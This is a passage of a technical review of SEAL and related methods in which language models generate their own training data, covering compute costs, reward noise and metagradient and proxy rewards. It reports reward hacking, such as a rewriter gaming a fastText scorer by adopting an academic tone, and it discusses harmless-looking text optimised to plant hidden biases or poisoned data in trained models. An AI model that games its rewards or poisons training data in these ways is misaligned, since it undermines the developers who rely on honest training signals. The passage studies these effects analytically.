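For the passages, N · M · S is 50 × 5 × 3, or 750 inner loops per round. Zweiger and colleagues report that these take about 6 hours on two Nvidia H100 data-center GPUs, which is 12 GPU-hours per round and 24 for both rounds. Dividing 6 hours by 750 gives 29 seconds per loop, close to the low end of the 30 to 45 seconds they report for evaluating a self-edit. The outer update adds very little time because it takes only ten optimizer steps.

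The puzzle experiment ran 165 fine-tunes (11 × 15 × 1) in 2 to 3 hours on one GPU, an average of 44 to 65 seconds each. Individual runs varied from half a minute to a few minutes, presumably because the model chose the augmentations and the number of epochs.

Both rounds of passage training would cost only $72 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, but that money buys few rewards. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, so a 7-billion-parameter judge could process a 350-token self-edit in about 5 trillion operations, or 0.025 seconds at an assumed 200 trillion operations per second. One inner loop uses 58 GPU-seconds, over 2,000 times as much, and SEAL runs three of them per self-edit. Checking a math answer against the known one takes almost no compute.

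The same kind of estimate suggests that SEAL's inner loop wastes most of its time. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or somewhat fewer with LoRA. If a passage and its list total 500 tokens, ten epochs need roughly 200 trillion operations, which take about one second. The paper doesn't break the time down, but the other 28 seconds probably go to loading and setup, to a hundred or so tiny training steps that leave the processor mostly idle, and to writing and grading the answers.

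The 24 GPU-hours also exclude the search for good inner-loop settings. Zweiger and colleagues list two LoRA ranks, two scaling values, five learning rates, five epoch counts and two batch sizes, for 200 combinations. Trying them all on 50 passages would take 10,000 fine-tunes, more than thirteen rounds' worth. They don't say how many they tried, but anyone who moves the method to a new model has to repeat some of this search.

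### What one score is worth

Suppose that a copy of the model, after its update, could answer 40 percent of all the questions a reader might plausibly ask about a passage. Ideally, the reward would be that 40 percent. The test contains only about five of those questions. If the copy's success on each question is independent of the others, the standard error is:

    √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.4 × 0.6 / 5 ) ≈ 0.22

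A copy with a true accuracy of 40 percent would therefore score exactly 40 percent only about a third of the time. (The figure of five questions comes from SEAL's test passages, and this calculation assumes that the training passages have about as many.)

SEAL averages three runs per self-edit, each with a different seed, but this reduces only the error that comes from randomness in fine-tuning. All three runs use the same five questions, so if a list leaves out a fact needed to answer one of them, the copy will probably get that question wrong every time.

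The two kinds of error can be separated:

    error² = V_questions / n + V_runs / (n · S)

V_questions is the variance between questions in how likely the copy is to answer them correctly, and V_runs is the average variance between runs on the same question. They add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. Nobody has published the split for SEAL. If the two are equal, the error falls from 0.22 with one seed to 0.18 with three, and unlimited seeds would lower it only to 0.15. The formula assumes that random variation in a run affects each question independently. But a fine-tune that damages the copy can make all five answers wrong at once, which makes single runs noisier and extra seeds more useful.

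Adding questions would help more than adding seeds. With 20 questions and a single run, the error would be 0.11, lower than unlimited seeds could achieve with five questions. This would also take a third as many fine-tunes as SEAL's three seeds, since extra questions add only testing time. Someone would have to write the questions, but it might be worth trying to have the model write its own, as Zweiger and colleagues suggest for passages that come with none.

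In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong and colleagues tested each updated copy of the model three times on the same questions and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in the copy's answers, but not the effect of which questions were chosen or of randomness in fine-tuning.

With five questions, the worse list can score higher by chance. Suppose list A covers 60 percent of the facts a reader might ask about, list B covers 50 percent, and a copy answers a question correctly exactly when its list covers the fact. If the five questions are random and the two lists' coverage is independent, A scores higher 50 percent of the time, B scores higher 26 percent of the time, and they tie 24 percent of the time. Extra seeds would not change these percentages, because whether a copy answers correctly depends only on its list.

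### Why the best of five looks better than it is

SEAL keeps the highest-scoring of five self-edits for each passage, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If all five self-edits gave a true accuracy of 40 percent, and each were scored in one run on five questions with independent errors, the top score would average 65 percent, which is 25 points too high because of selection alone.

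This inflation doesn't affect SEAL's reported 47.0 percent, because that score comes from new self-edits for new passages. But it would mislead anyone who used the scores of the winning self-edits to track progress during training.

The edit policy benefits from the winner's true lead over an average list, which can be much smaller than its measured lead. Suppose the true accuracies of the model's lists for a passage have a standard deviation of 10 points (a guess), and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 18 points (from the three-seed estimate above). The scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 18²), or about 21 points. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to lead by about 24 points. Only 10²/(10² + 18²) of that lead, or 24 percent, is real. The winner is therefore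 about 6 points better than an average list, compared with 12 points if the scores had no error.

So the noise would waste about half of the possible gain from selection, but the other half is still useful. Six points is at least the right order of magnitude for SEAL, where accuracy rose by 4.0 points after the first round. The noise also partly averages out across 50 passages, since a lucky quirk in one winning list is unlikely to recur in the others.

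The estimate may be a little pessimistic, because a very hard question lowers the scores of all five lists, and an error they all share doesn't change their ranking. If half the error variance is shared this way, the winner's real lead rises to about 7 points.

Cheong and colleagues also used 750 fine-tunes, but they tested 15 self-edits per passage with one fine-tune each. Under the same assumptions and with an error of 22 points, the best-scoring self-edit of the 15 would appear to be 42 points better than average but would truly be about 7 points better. The extra candidates therefore slightly more than make up for the noisier scores. Because Cheong and colleagues kept the best two, the average true lead would be about 6 points, almost the same as with SEAL's design.

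### Larger models and later uses

The formula also roughly estimates what larger experiments would take. The last three rows below assume that the time per fine-tune is proportional to both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

| Experiment | Fine-tunes per round | GPU-seconds per fine-tune | GPU-hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's puzzles, 1 billion parameters | 165 | 44–65 | 2–3 |
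| SEAL's passages, 7 billion | 750 | 58 | 12 |
| 70 billion, same text | 750 | 580 | 120 |
| 7 billion, ten times the text | 750 | 580 | 120 |
| 70 billion, ten times the text | 750 | 5,800 | 1,200 |

If most of SEAL's 29 seconds is fixed overhead, the true increase would be smaller. But a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on one H100 at the usual precision, and splitting it across several GPUs adds communication time. A company that trains large models could afford any of these rounds, but it would struggle to afford the tens of thousands of rewards that a long policy-gradient run uses.

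Whether training the policy is worth the expense depends on how often someone uses it and how well a better prompt would have worked. Let F be the cost of training the policy, P the cost of finding a good prompt, and s the amount the policy saves on each later passage. Training recovers its extra cost after (F − P)/s passages.

SEAL's two rounds took 1,500 inner loops. Testing five prompts on 50 passages, with one run each, would take 250, which is 1,250 fewer. If the prompted model needs one extra fine-tune per passage to match the trained policy's accuracy, the policy would make up that difference after about 1,250 passages. If it saved only a tenth of a fine-tune per passage, it would take 12,500. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model, because a larger model increases the compute used in training and the compute saved later in the same proportion.

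If a prompt works as well as the trained policy, training the policy isn't worthwhile, however many times it is used. Asking for a long list did as well as the policy trained with SEAL's standard template. Someone with thousands of passages would also probably train on all of them together, and the benefit of SEAL's reinforcement learning is much less certain in that setting.

### Making the full test cheaper

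LoRA saves more memory than time. Fully fine-tuning a model with Adam, a common optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for 7 billion weights, more than the 80 GB on an H100. With LoRA, the frozen weights take about 14 GB and the adapter adds little. The time saving is limited because every training step still has to run the text through the whole model and back.

A limit on training steps saves time more directly. Zweiger and colleagues limited both the number of samples and the number of steps in the puzzle experiment because the runs were slow. A script can calculate the number of steps from the settings and the number of examples, so it can reject a configuration that exceeds the limit without running it. However, a puzzle that needs a longer update can't contribute any training examples.

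Training several adapters in parallel looks promising for the passages. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so several adapters can share one copy of the model in memory while each learns from a different self-edit. SEAL trains on one short document per step, which uses little of the processor's capacity, so a step that combined documents from eight self-edits might take only slightly longer. The time saved would depend on how much of the 29 seconds goes to training, since parallel adapters wouldn't shorten the wait for a grader.

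Researchers could also drop weak candidates early by running each of the five self-edits once and giving only the two highest scorers two more runs each. That takes nine runs per passage instead of 15, or 450 per round instead of 750. The first run will sometimes eliminate the best self-edit through bad luck. But some of that bad luck comes from which questions were chosen, and two more runs on the same questions wouldn't have corrected it.

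Each of these methods still requires at least one fine-tune per scored self-edit. Metagradient rewards, which use derivatives to estimate each training example's effect, get more information from a single training run. A proxy reward scores a self-edit without a training run.

### A reward without a training run

A proxy reward scores the text by features that should make it good training data. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, used one to train a model that rewrites web pages for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Their reward for turning page x into page x′ is:

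    r = 3 · [ Q(x′) − Q(x) ] + 1[same meaning] + 1[same structure] + 1[not too long]

Q, which has a maximum of 5, is a score from DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rates text on 13 criteria such as coherence and focus. Each of the other terms is 1 if the rewrite passes a check and 0 if it fails. The first check uses a small language model to compare the meanings of the two texts, the second uses another model to judge whether the layout is the same, and the third requires the rewrite to be at most 25 percent longer than the original. Raising the quality score by one point therefore counts as much as passing all three checks.

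Yu and Xiong trained a 4-billion-parameter rewriter on this reward with GRPO. They then pretrained new models on a mixture of original and rewritten pages and tested them on 22 tasks. They still needed training runs to judge whether the method had worked, but only one per finished rewriter instead of one per rewrite. The scores below are for models with 400 million parameters, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

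| Pages used for pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pages only | 19.0 |
| With rewrites from the untrained rewriter | 19.8 |
| With the same, after describing the rewards in its prompt | 19.9 |
| With rewrites from a rewriter trained on quality alone | 19.5 |
| With rewrites from the fully trained rewriter | 21.7 |

In the third row, a control that would also be useful for SEAL, the rewriter was told what the reward measured. This barely helped, so this prompt couldn't replace reinforcement learning. When Yu and Xiong repeated the first row with three different samples of original pages, the standard deviation was only 0.025 points. They didn't repeat the reinforcement learning, so the variation between trained rewriters is unknown. The best relative gain over original pages shrank with model size, from 14.5 percent for the smallest models to 3.7 percent for models with 2.8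 billion parameters.

Training the 4-billion-parameter rewriter took 192 GPU-hours, and a 1-billion-parameter version that did about as well took 29. Yu and Xiong report a saving of up to 87 times, but that is relative to rewriting the pages with a 70-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't measure how much a proxy saves over a nested loop. Their training ran for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 24, so it scored at least 48,000 rewrites. Fine-tuning once for each rewrite, at SEAL's 58 GPU-seconds, would take about 770 GPU-hours, roughly four times what it took to train the larger rewriter. If the batch size counts pages, with eight rewrites of each, the ratio is about 32.

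### How proxy rewards fail

The fourth row of the table shows a common failure. Without the three checks, the rewriter quickly reached a high quality score, but its rewrites drifted from the originals in meaning, layout and length. Models trained on these rewrites did slightly worse than models trained on the untrained rewriter's output.

Yu and Xiong also tried replacing DataMan with fastText, a simple classifier that looks at short sequences of words. fastText was much better at choosing web pages. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 28.6 when trained on pages picked by fastText, 25.6 on pages picked by DataMan, and 25.0 on random pages. But fastText failed as a reward because the rewriter learned that it could get a high score just by using an academic tone. This kind of flaw matters less in a filter because people didn't write the texts to maximize its score, as the rewriter is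 trained to do.

Their third candidate was closer to SEAL's reward. It measured how much training on a rewrite changed a partly trained 400-million-parameter model's performance on a reference set of tasks. This reward stayed low, then fell to zero as the rewriter stopped changing the pages. Yu and Xiong suspect that the signal was too fine-grained to optimize. One web page barely affects a model's general ability, whereas ten epochs on a list of facts can greatly affect its answers to questions about those facts. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against SEAL, whose reward did lead to improvement, but it suggests that a measured reward works only when the update is large enough to clearly change the test score.

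For SEAL's passages, a proxy wouldn't need to be very accurate to match the full loop. Under the assumptions used earlier, the average of three runs has a correlation of only about 0.49 with a self-edit's true quality, so a proxy with the same correlation would pick equally good self-edits without any fine-tuning. If the self-edits' true quality varies more than assumed, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the proxy would need a correlation of about 0.74.

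One possible proxy is a pattern match that counts how many of the reference answers appear in the list. The model could easily exploit this, even without seeing the questions, by listing every name, date and number in the passage, but a copy trained on "Kennedy. Wiesner. 1961." would learn almost nothing. A better proxy would put the list in the original model's prompt and have it answer the questions from that. Bare names wouldn't be enough to pass this test, but it measures only whether the list contains the information in a readable form, not how much a copy would learn by training on it.

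The scored self-edits from one SEAL round would be enough for a first check of either proxy. The correlation would look low at first, because even a perfect measure of quality would correlate only 0.49 with scores this noisy, so researchers would want extra questions for at least some of the passages. If the prompt-based test did reasonably well, they could use it to discard three of the five lists for each passage and run the full loop on the other two. That would take 300 fine-tunes per round instead of 750, and the final choice would still be based on the updated model's measured performance.

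## Scoring each training example instead of each whole update

Unlike proxy rewards, metagradient rewards still require the training run, which they use to score each training example separately. SEAL gives a whole list one score, which doesn't show which lines helped. Repeating the fine-tune without each line in turn would show this, but a ten-line list would need ten extra fine-tunes. A set of 100,000 training examples would need 100,000, which is far too many to run.

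### Two examples and their weights

Suppose each training example i has a weight w_i that multiplies its loss. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and a weight of 0 removes the example. Let A(w) be the model that training with these weights produces, and let Φ be the metric that the finished model should do well on. The metagradient for example i is:

    τ_i = ∂Φ(A(w)) / ∂w_i,  with every weight at 1

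If τ_i is positive, counting the example slightly more would raise the metric.

A very small model is enough to show the calculation. The model is a single number, its estimate of a quantity whose true value is 2, and it starts at 0. Example A gives the value as 3 and example B gives it as −1. One training step moves the estimate by half its distance from each example's value, times the example's weight:

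    estimate = 0.5 · (3 · w_A − 1 · w_B)

With both weights at 1, the estimate is 1. If the metric is −(estimate − 2)², the model scores −1, and raising the estimate slightly would improve that score at a rate of 2 per unit. A's weight moves the estimate by 1.5 per unit and B's by −0.5, so the metagradients are 2 × 1.5 = 3 for A and 2 × (−0.5) = −1 for B. This scores both examples from one training run. A gets a good score even though the value it gives is wrong, because a metagradient only measures how changing an example's weight would affect the metric.

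These scores describe small changes in the weights, and can be well off for large ones.

| Change | Predicted change in metric | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| A's weight rises to 1.1 | +0.30 | +0.28 |
| B removed | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| A removed | −3.00 | −5.25 |
| A counted twice | +3.00 | +0.75 |

Counting A twice pushes the estimate past the true value, to 2.5, and the derivative doesn't capture this overshoot. In real training runs with many examples, each one matters less and the prediction can be much more accurate. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such predictions almost perfectly matched the effect of removing training data. The paper assumes that training is smooth, so that small changes in the weights have controlled effects, and that every source of randomness is fixed.

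### Differentiating a whole training run

Training a language model takes many steps, each of which depends on the one before. Applying the chain rule backward through them requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), storing every intermediate calculation would take terabytes even for a toy model that recognizes handwritten digits.

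The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. For T steps and a chosen number k, it keeps about k · log_k(T) states and takes as much computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs. With 100 steps and k = 10, that means about 20 saved states instead of 100, and the computation of three training runs. The result is exact, apart from rounding.

One backward pass gives the metagradient of one metric with respect to all the training examples, but each additional metric needs its own pass. This suits a data generator, which may write thousands of examples to improve a single metric.

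Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact metagradients of standard training routines are often infinite or unhelpful for optimization, because the outcome changes too abruptly with the training setup. They had to modify the routines to make the outcome vary more smoothly.

### The Dataset Policy Gradient

Thrush and colleagues turn metagradients into rewards for a text generator. Their method, the Dataset Policy Gradient or DPG, repeats these steps:

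1. Give the generator a batch of Wikipedia articles and sample four rephrasings of each.
2. Train a fresh copy of the target model on all the rephrasings, with every weight at 1.
3. Compute the metric Φ on the trained copy.
4. Differentiate Φ with respect to each rephrasing's weight.
5. Use these derivatives as rewards for GRPO, which compares the four rephrasings of each article.
6. Discard the trained copy.

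In all the experiments, the generator started as a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. It was prompted to rephrase the article without changing the meaning, and the prompt didn't mention the metric.

The largest experiment trained the target on 98,304 rephrasings in each round, and one training run and its backward pass produced a reward for each. Scoring every rephrasing with a separate fine-tune at SEAL's speed would take nearly 1,600 GPU-hours.

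### What the theorem covers

Updating the generator changes which texts it writes, whereas a metagradient measures the effect of giving the existing texts more or less weight. Theorem 3.1 in the DPG paper bounds the error from using this reweighting to approximate a change in the texts.

Suppose an update raises the probability of a certain text from 10 to 11 percent. A newly sampled dataset would contain 10 percent more copies of it on average. DPG in effect keeps the old dataset and counts each copy 1.1 times. The average push on the target model is the same either way, but the noise differs. If each copy pushes with a strength of 1, the average squared push is 0.11 for the new dataset and 0.10 × 1.1², or 0.121, for the reweighted one. The proof limits how far this difference can carry the two trained models apart, and so how much the two gradients can differ:

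    error = O( η^(1/4) · B^(−1/2) + √(ηT) )

Here η is the target model's learning rate, B is the number of examples per step and T is the number of steps. The approximation improves with a lower learning rate, larger batches and fewer steps. The O means that the formula leaves out constants.

With the settings of the largest experiment (η = 0.000005, B = 1,024 and T = 96), the two terms are about 0.0015 and 0.022. With SEAL's settings for a ten-line list and its passage (a learning rate of 0.001, one document per step and 110 steps), they are 0.18 and 0.33. Without the constants, these figures don't give the size of the error, but they suggest that SEAL's aggressive inner loop is a bad fit for this guarantee.

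The theorem also makes assumptions that don't hold in the experiments. It covers the plain policy gradient, not GRPO, and a target model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. One of its conditions, which Thrush and colleagues call fairly standard smoothness assumptions, is that the training loss is convex, which implies that any local minimum is also a global minimum, but a language model's loss isn't convex in its weights.

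The difference in optimizer between the proof and the experiments matters most, because DPG worked best by far when the target model trained with Adam, and on several tasks it worked only with Adam. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam but don't prove one, so the evidence that DPG works with Adam is only experimental.

Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which changes how much credit an example should get. On its first step, with no history, it moves almost every weight by about the same distance, and the gradient mainly determines the direction. An example can therefore change a weight's direction when the others are evenly split, but it makes no difference when nearly all of them already push the same way. SGD would give the example the same credit in both cases. This probably explains part of why metagradients computed through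 SGD did much worse, even after a search over as many as 14 learning rates.

### Patterns in the weights

To test how precisely text can control training, Thrush and colleagues chose some strange targets, including drawing a QR code in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They picked a 21-by-21 square of numbers in its output matrix, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Each number represented one pixel, whose color depended on whether training raised or lowered the number. After 200 rounds, 96 steps of ordinary training on the generator's rephrasings produced a QR code that a phone could scan.

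Chance can't explain a match across 441 pixels. But the group ran this experiment only once and, during training, didn't validate it on articles the generator hadn't seen. The result therefore shows that such control is possible, but not how reliably the method achieves it.

A smaller target picture, the number 67 drawn in 6 by 7 pixels, let the group compare more optimizers and metagradients covering different numbers of steps. Each version used about 3.9 million rephrasings in total, and each test trained GPT-2 for 96 steps on rephrasings of new articles. Only the version with Adam and 96-step metagradients got every pixel right. Its first attempt came close, and the second, with a different sample of articles, succeeded. Covering more steps generally made the results more stable but had only a weak effect on accuracy.

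The third target was a lower norm for the whole output matrix, which measures the overall size of its numbers. DPG again made reasonable progress only with the Adam optimizer. The changes were small, partly because 96 training steps at a low learning rate can't move the weights far. When the metagradient covered only one step, progress stopped early.

### A new language and an identifier

Nobody knows what text that lowers a weight norm should look like, so Thrush and colleagues also chose targets for which the right kind of text is easy to recognize. They used the target model's loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian translations of LAMBADA, a set of short narrative passages. Although the articles and the prompt were in English, the generator learned to write in the right language in all four cases with Adam.

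However, the results can hardly be called translated rephrasings. In the printed Spanish samples, an article about the Armenian politician Vardan Bostanjyan first becomes an English story with invented characters and later a Spanish one, and his name is gone by the end. The prompt still included the instruction to keep the meaning, but the reward didn't measure meaning, and imitating LAMBADA's stories lowered the loss.

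The group then trained Llama on 10 million tokens from each generator, far more than the single training step the generators had been optimized for. The table gives perplexity on held-out LAMBADA passages. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each point, so lower is better.

| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 204 | 89 | 129 |
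| Untrained generator | 141 | 218 | 97 | 145 |
| Generator rewarded with the final metric | 132 | 229 | 97 | 138 |
| Generator with SGD metagradients | 99 | 54 | 48 | 87 |
| Generator with Adam metagradients | 64 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
| LAMBADA's own training passages | 44 | 18 | 22 | 30 |

The synthetic text gave most of the benefit of training on real passages. It also helped the base version of Llama 3.2, for which the generator had not been optimized. The SGD row complicates the claim that metagradients need Adam, because that generator's text cut the Spanish perplexity by nearly three quarters even though it was in the wrong language. SGD metagradients evidently carry a useful signal, though a weaker one than Adam metagradients do.

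Simpler rewards did badly. One was the probability, according to a fastText classifier, that the text was in the target language. The Spanish generator trained on it briefly produced real Spanish, then settled into repeating "el año en el año". DPG's generators kept producing varied text, presumably because a model learns little about Spanish stories from many copies of one phrase.

The last target was a UUID, a random identifier of 32 characters, and the metric was the target model's loss on that string. The generator would never have written it by chance. But text that slightly resembles the string also slightly lowers the loss, so reinforcement learning can improve the generator gradually. The first printed sample is a summary of the article, the next has zeros in the layout of a UUID, and the one after that has many of the right characters. The final generator had learned the identifier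 and wrote an unrelated algebra exercise after it.

### When the final metric is the reward

One baseline in these experiments scores rephrasings much as SEAL does. It trains a target model on a set of rephrasings, measures the final metric, and gives every rephrasing in the set that score. On the language task, each round had four sets of 256 rephrasings, so 1,024 texts shared only four rewards. This baseline never reliably learned the right language and never produced any part of the identifier more often than before. In the table above, its text was about as useful as the untrained generator's.

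This is good evidence that scoring examples individually helps when a dataset is large. It is much weaker evidence about SEAL, which fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, so each score covers one piece of the model's writing rather than 256 pieces written for different articles. SEAL's update is also strong enough to change many answers, while the baseline's target model took only one step on the language task. The baseline also used GRPO, which SEAL's developers had abandoned.

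A fair comparison would keep SEAL's passages and fine-tuning but reward each line of a list separately. Thrush and colleagues didn't run one, because they considered SEAL's scoring unworkable for their own tasks.

### MASS and self-written practice problems

Kaya and Rui apply metagradients to a task more like SEAL's, in which a model writes training data for itself. Their system, MASS, reads a math problem and writes practice problems with solutions. The model then trains on these with a short LoRA update and attempts the original problem.

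During training, the model writes 12 practice examples for each problem. A second, smaller network called the scorer gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, and the update uses these weights. Differentiating the loss on the original problem through the update shows whether each weight should have been higher or lower. The scorer learns from that directly, and the generator receives it as a reward:

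    reward for example i = −∂L / ∂s_i

L is the loss on the original problem after the update, and s_i is the weight of example i. An example gets a positive reward if increasing its weight would have lowered L. At test time, MASS does not use the scorer and trains on six new examples with equal weight.

Thrush and colleagues describe MASS as a one-step method that leaves out the optimizer's effects. MASS actually takes two steps, which is still a very short run.

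The base model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and training used 1,000 problems. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 43.6 |
| Update on existing practice problems | 41.2 |
| Update on the untrained model's own problems | 46.6 |
| GRPO on solving problems, no update | 49.1 |
| MASS, learning from reference solutions | 54.1 |
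| MASS, learning from its own checked solutions | 59.0 |

MASS's lead of 9.9 points over GRPO is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But MASS also trains its generator to solve problems, so the model may simply have become better at math. The GRPO row controls for this only in part, since the two kinds of training differ. The published table doesn't include the MASS-trained model without its practice update, which would have separated the effect of this training from that of the update. It also doesn't include a version that gives all 12 examples one shared score, which would show whether individual rewards were needed.

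### SynPro and cheaper estimates of influence

Full metagradients are a lot of machinery if a rough estimate will do. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, by the same two researchers as *RePro*, estimates an example's influence without differentiating through any training run. Their system, SynPro, rewrites a limited collection of web pages so that a new model can learn more from them. Its reward adds an influence term to the quality and faithfulness terms that *RePro* used:

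    r = quality + faithfulness + 3 · influence

SynPro estimates a text's influence, which is how much training the current model on that text would change its loss on a reference set. It trains the model on the reference set once, then measures how much the loss on each text falls. For a small SGD step, the two changes in loss are approximately equal because both depend on the product of the text's gradient and the reference set's gradient. After that one update, scoring a text takes only two forward passes.

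In the main ablation, a 400-million-parameter model learned from 0.8 billion tokens of original text. The table's last column shows how far each method closed the gap between repeating that text and having plenty of new text.

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 46.8 | 0 |
| SynPro without reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 39 |
| SynPro without the quality reward | 47.9 | 26 |
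| SynPro without the faithfulness reward | 48.5 | 39 |
| SynPro without the influence reward | 49.1 | 52 |
| Full SynPro | 50.3 | 79 |
| New original text | 51.2 | 100 |

The influence reward added 1.2 points of accuracy, less than either of the other two rewards. The table has no error margins, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a gain is consistent with how the generator's output changed. Between the first and last versions of the generator, the share of factual questions among its reformatted texts rose from 45 to 54 percent, which suggests that its output shifted toward facts the model still lacked. At 2 billion parameters, full SynPro scored 58.6 percent, compared with 54.5 for repetition and 57.8 for new text, but the influence reward was not tested separately at that size.

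This success is a little surprising because SynPro's estimate is a one-step SGD approximation, the kind that did worst in the DPG experiments, and a similar reward that the same researchers tried in *RePro* failed outright. But SynPro's goal is easier than drawing a QR code, because its text only has to be useful on the whole. The other two rewards keep the text readable and true to its source. With the faithfulness reward, 96 percent of the reformatted texts were faithful to the original page, compared with 55 percent without it.

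*Optimsyn* falls between the two methods. It uses a first-order estimate but accounts for Adam, and rewards a model that writes instructions for producing question-answer pairs. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the resulting pairs raised its score on a set of history questions from 22.8 to 57.0 percent, compared with 52.8 for the best of eight existing datasets. Results in medicine were mixed. On one health test, the new pairs gave a score of 57.0, while an existing dataset gave 60.5. The medical reward also used the test questions of MedQA, one of the benchmarks in the final evaluation, so the MedQA score isn't independent. The other datasets differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the influence reward.

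### What a metagradient can't score

A metagradient needs a differentiable metric, and SEAL's count of correct answers isn't differentiable. The probability of the reference answer could replace it, but O'Neill and colleagues' results on streams of facts suggest that the two measures don't always change together.

MASS has a partial solution. The updated model attempts the problem six times, a checker picks out the correct attempts, and the loss on those attempts becomes the metric. This works for any task with a checker, but when every attempt fails, there is no loss to differentiate.

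Because the approximation is local, it can also undervalue repeated information. If ten lines state the same fact, each may get almost no credit because the other nine would teach it anyway, even though removing all ten would make the model miss a question it now gets right. This could be an advantage for a data generator. Nobody seems to have tried scoring all of SEAL's lists for a passage in one pooled run, which would give less credit to repetition and might prevent the loss of variety that Tang and colleagues found.

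Memory is a constraint, though a shrinking one. With Adam, a saved state includes every weight and two running averages for each. At four bytes per number, one state of a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model takes 84 GB, and 20 states take about 1.7 TB. LoRA would make the states much smaller. Engstrom and colleagues report that REPLAY can handle models with billions of parameters and thousands of steps, and *GUILD* (2026), which uses it to score demonstrations for training robots, calls its memory needs practical. Still, Thrush and colleagues used metagradients over many steps only with GPT-2, and were limited to one step with the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

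### Ordinary text with hidden effects

In the last round of the "67" experiment, the generator was still writing readable biographies of a German rally co-driver. The biographies showed no sign of the picture that training on such texts would leave in GPT-2. Thrush and colleagues point out that developers could use the same control to steer a model toward skills they want, and an attacker could use it to publish harmless-looking text that builds a bias into any model trained on it.

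The experiments support only part of this warning. When the target was a lower weight norm, the generator's output had turned into strings of unrelated words by round 48, which any quality filter would catch. The hidden picture covers 42 of GPT-2's roughly 39 million output weights and has no known effect on what the model writes. None of these experiments used ordinary prose to install a harmful behavior. Engstrom and colleagues, however, used metagradients to design poisoned training images that lowered a classifier's accuracy from 92 to 78 percent, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91.

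SEAL optimizes its text far less. Its model imitated about 100 self-edits, whereas the "67" generator learned from millions of scored rephrasings, so SEAL is unlikely to produce a hidden side effect this precise. But reading the self-edits is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a reader can't tell what training on a statement will do, even after checking that it is true. Developers would also need to test the updated model on tasks that the reward doesn't measure.

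## Training a separate data writer by its student's progress

In SEAL, the same model writes the training text and learns from it, so each round of reinforcement learning changes both the writer and the learner. Zweiger and colleagues describe an alternative that they did not test. A teacher model would write the self-edits, a separate student model would train on them, and reinforcement learning would reward the teacher for the student's improvement.

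### What separation changes

Let φ be the teacher's weights and θ the student's, and let R be the student's improvement after training on material X. The gradient of the teacher's average reward, J, is:

    ∇J = E_X~p(·; φ) [ R(X, θ) · ∇log p(X; φ) ]

R doesn't depend on φ, so there is no second term like the one SEAL's developers had to drop. If the student is reset to the same starting weights after each test, as the target model is in the Dataset Policy Gradient, researchers could also reuse old scores with the usual probability-ratio correction.

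Keeping the teacher and student separate also lets developers replace the student. For instance, they can train the teacher on a small model's progress and then use the teacher's text to train a larger one. Researchers can also tell whether gains come from better writing or better learning, which they can't do from SEAL's results. The main drawback is that the system has to store and run two sets of weights.

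### How SOAR trains its teacher

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a system of this kind for math problems. The teacher and student both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning commonly runs into difficulty when a model fails every attempt at a problem, because there is nothing to reinforce. SOAR's teacher addresses this by writing easier problems that get the student started.

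To find hard problems, the group sampled 128 solutions to each problem in three collections of competition math and kept the problems with no correct solution. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each set for training and half for testing. Each step of the outer loop then works as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, and a script divides them into four sets of 64.
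2. Four copies of the student train on each set, for ten steps of reinforcement learning.
3. Each copy attempts 64 hard problems from the training half. Its gain is its accuracy minus that of the student before the ten steps.
4. The average gain of the four copies becomes the reward for all 64 problems in the set.
5. A policy-gradient method called RLOO updates the teacher.

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three sets from each set's reward and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

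The teacher never sees the hard problems. Its prompt is always the same and only suggests some math subjects. In early trials, when the prompt included example questions, the teacher often copied them.

The student normally returns to its starting weights after each test. But when the average reward over three steps exceeds 1 percentage point, SOAR makes a student trained on the best set the new starting point, which Sundaram and colleagues call a promotion. One point is less than one extra problem out of 64, but the average covers 48 student runs, so it is steadier than any single score. After a promotion, the old problems help less and the teacher has to find new ones. No run had more than four promotions.

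### How much the students gained

To test the teacher's problems, the group trained fresh copies of the original model on both those problems and the real hard ones. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| What the student trained on | MATH (%) | HARP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Hard problems, with four times as many attempts | 12.4 | not reported |
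| Also 128 problems from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 |
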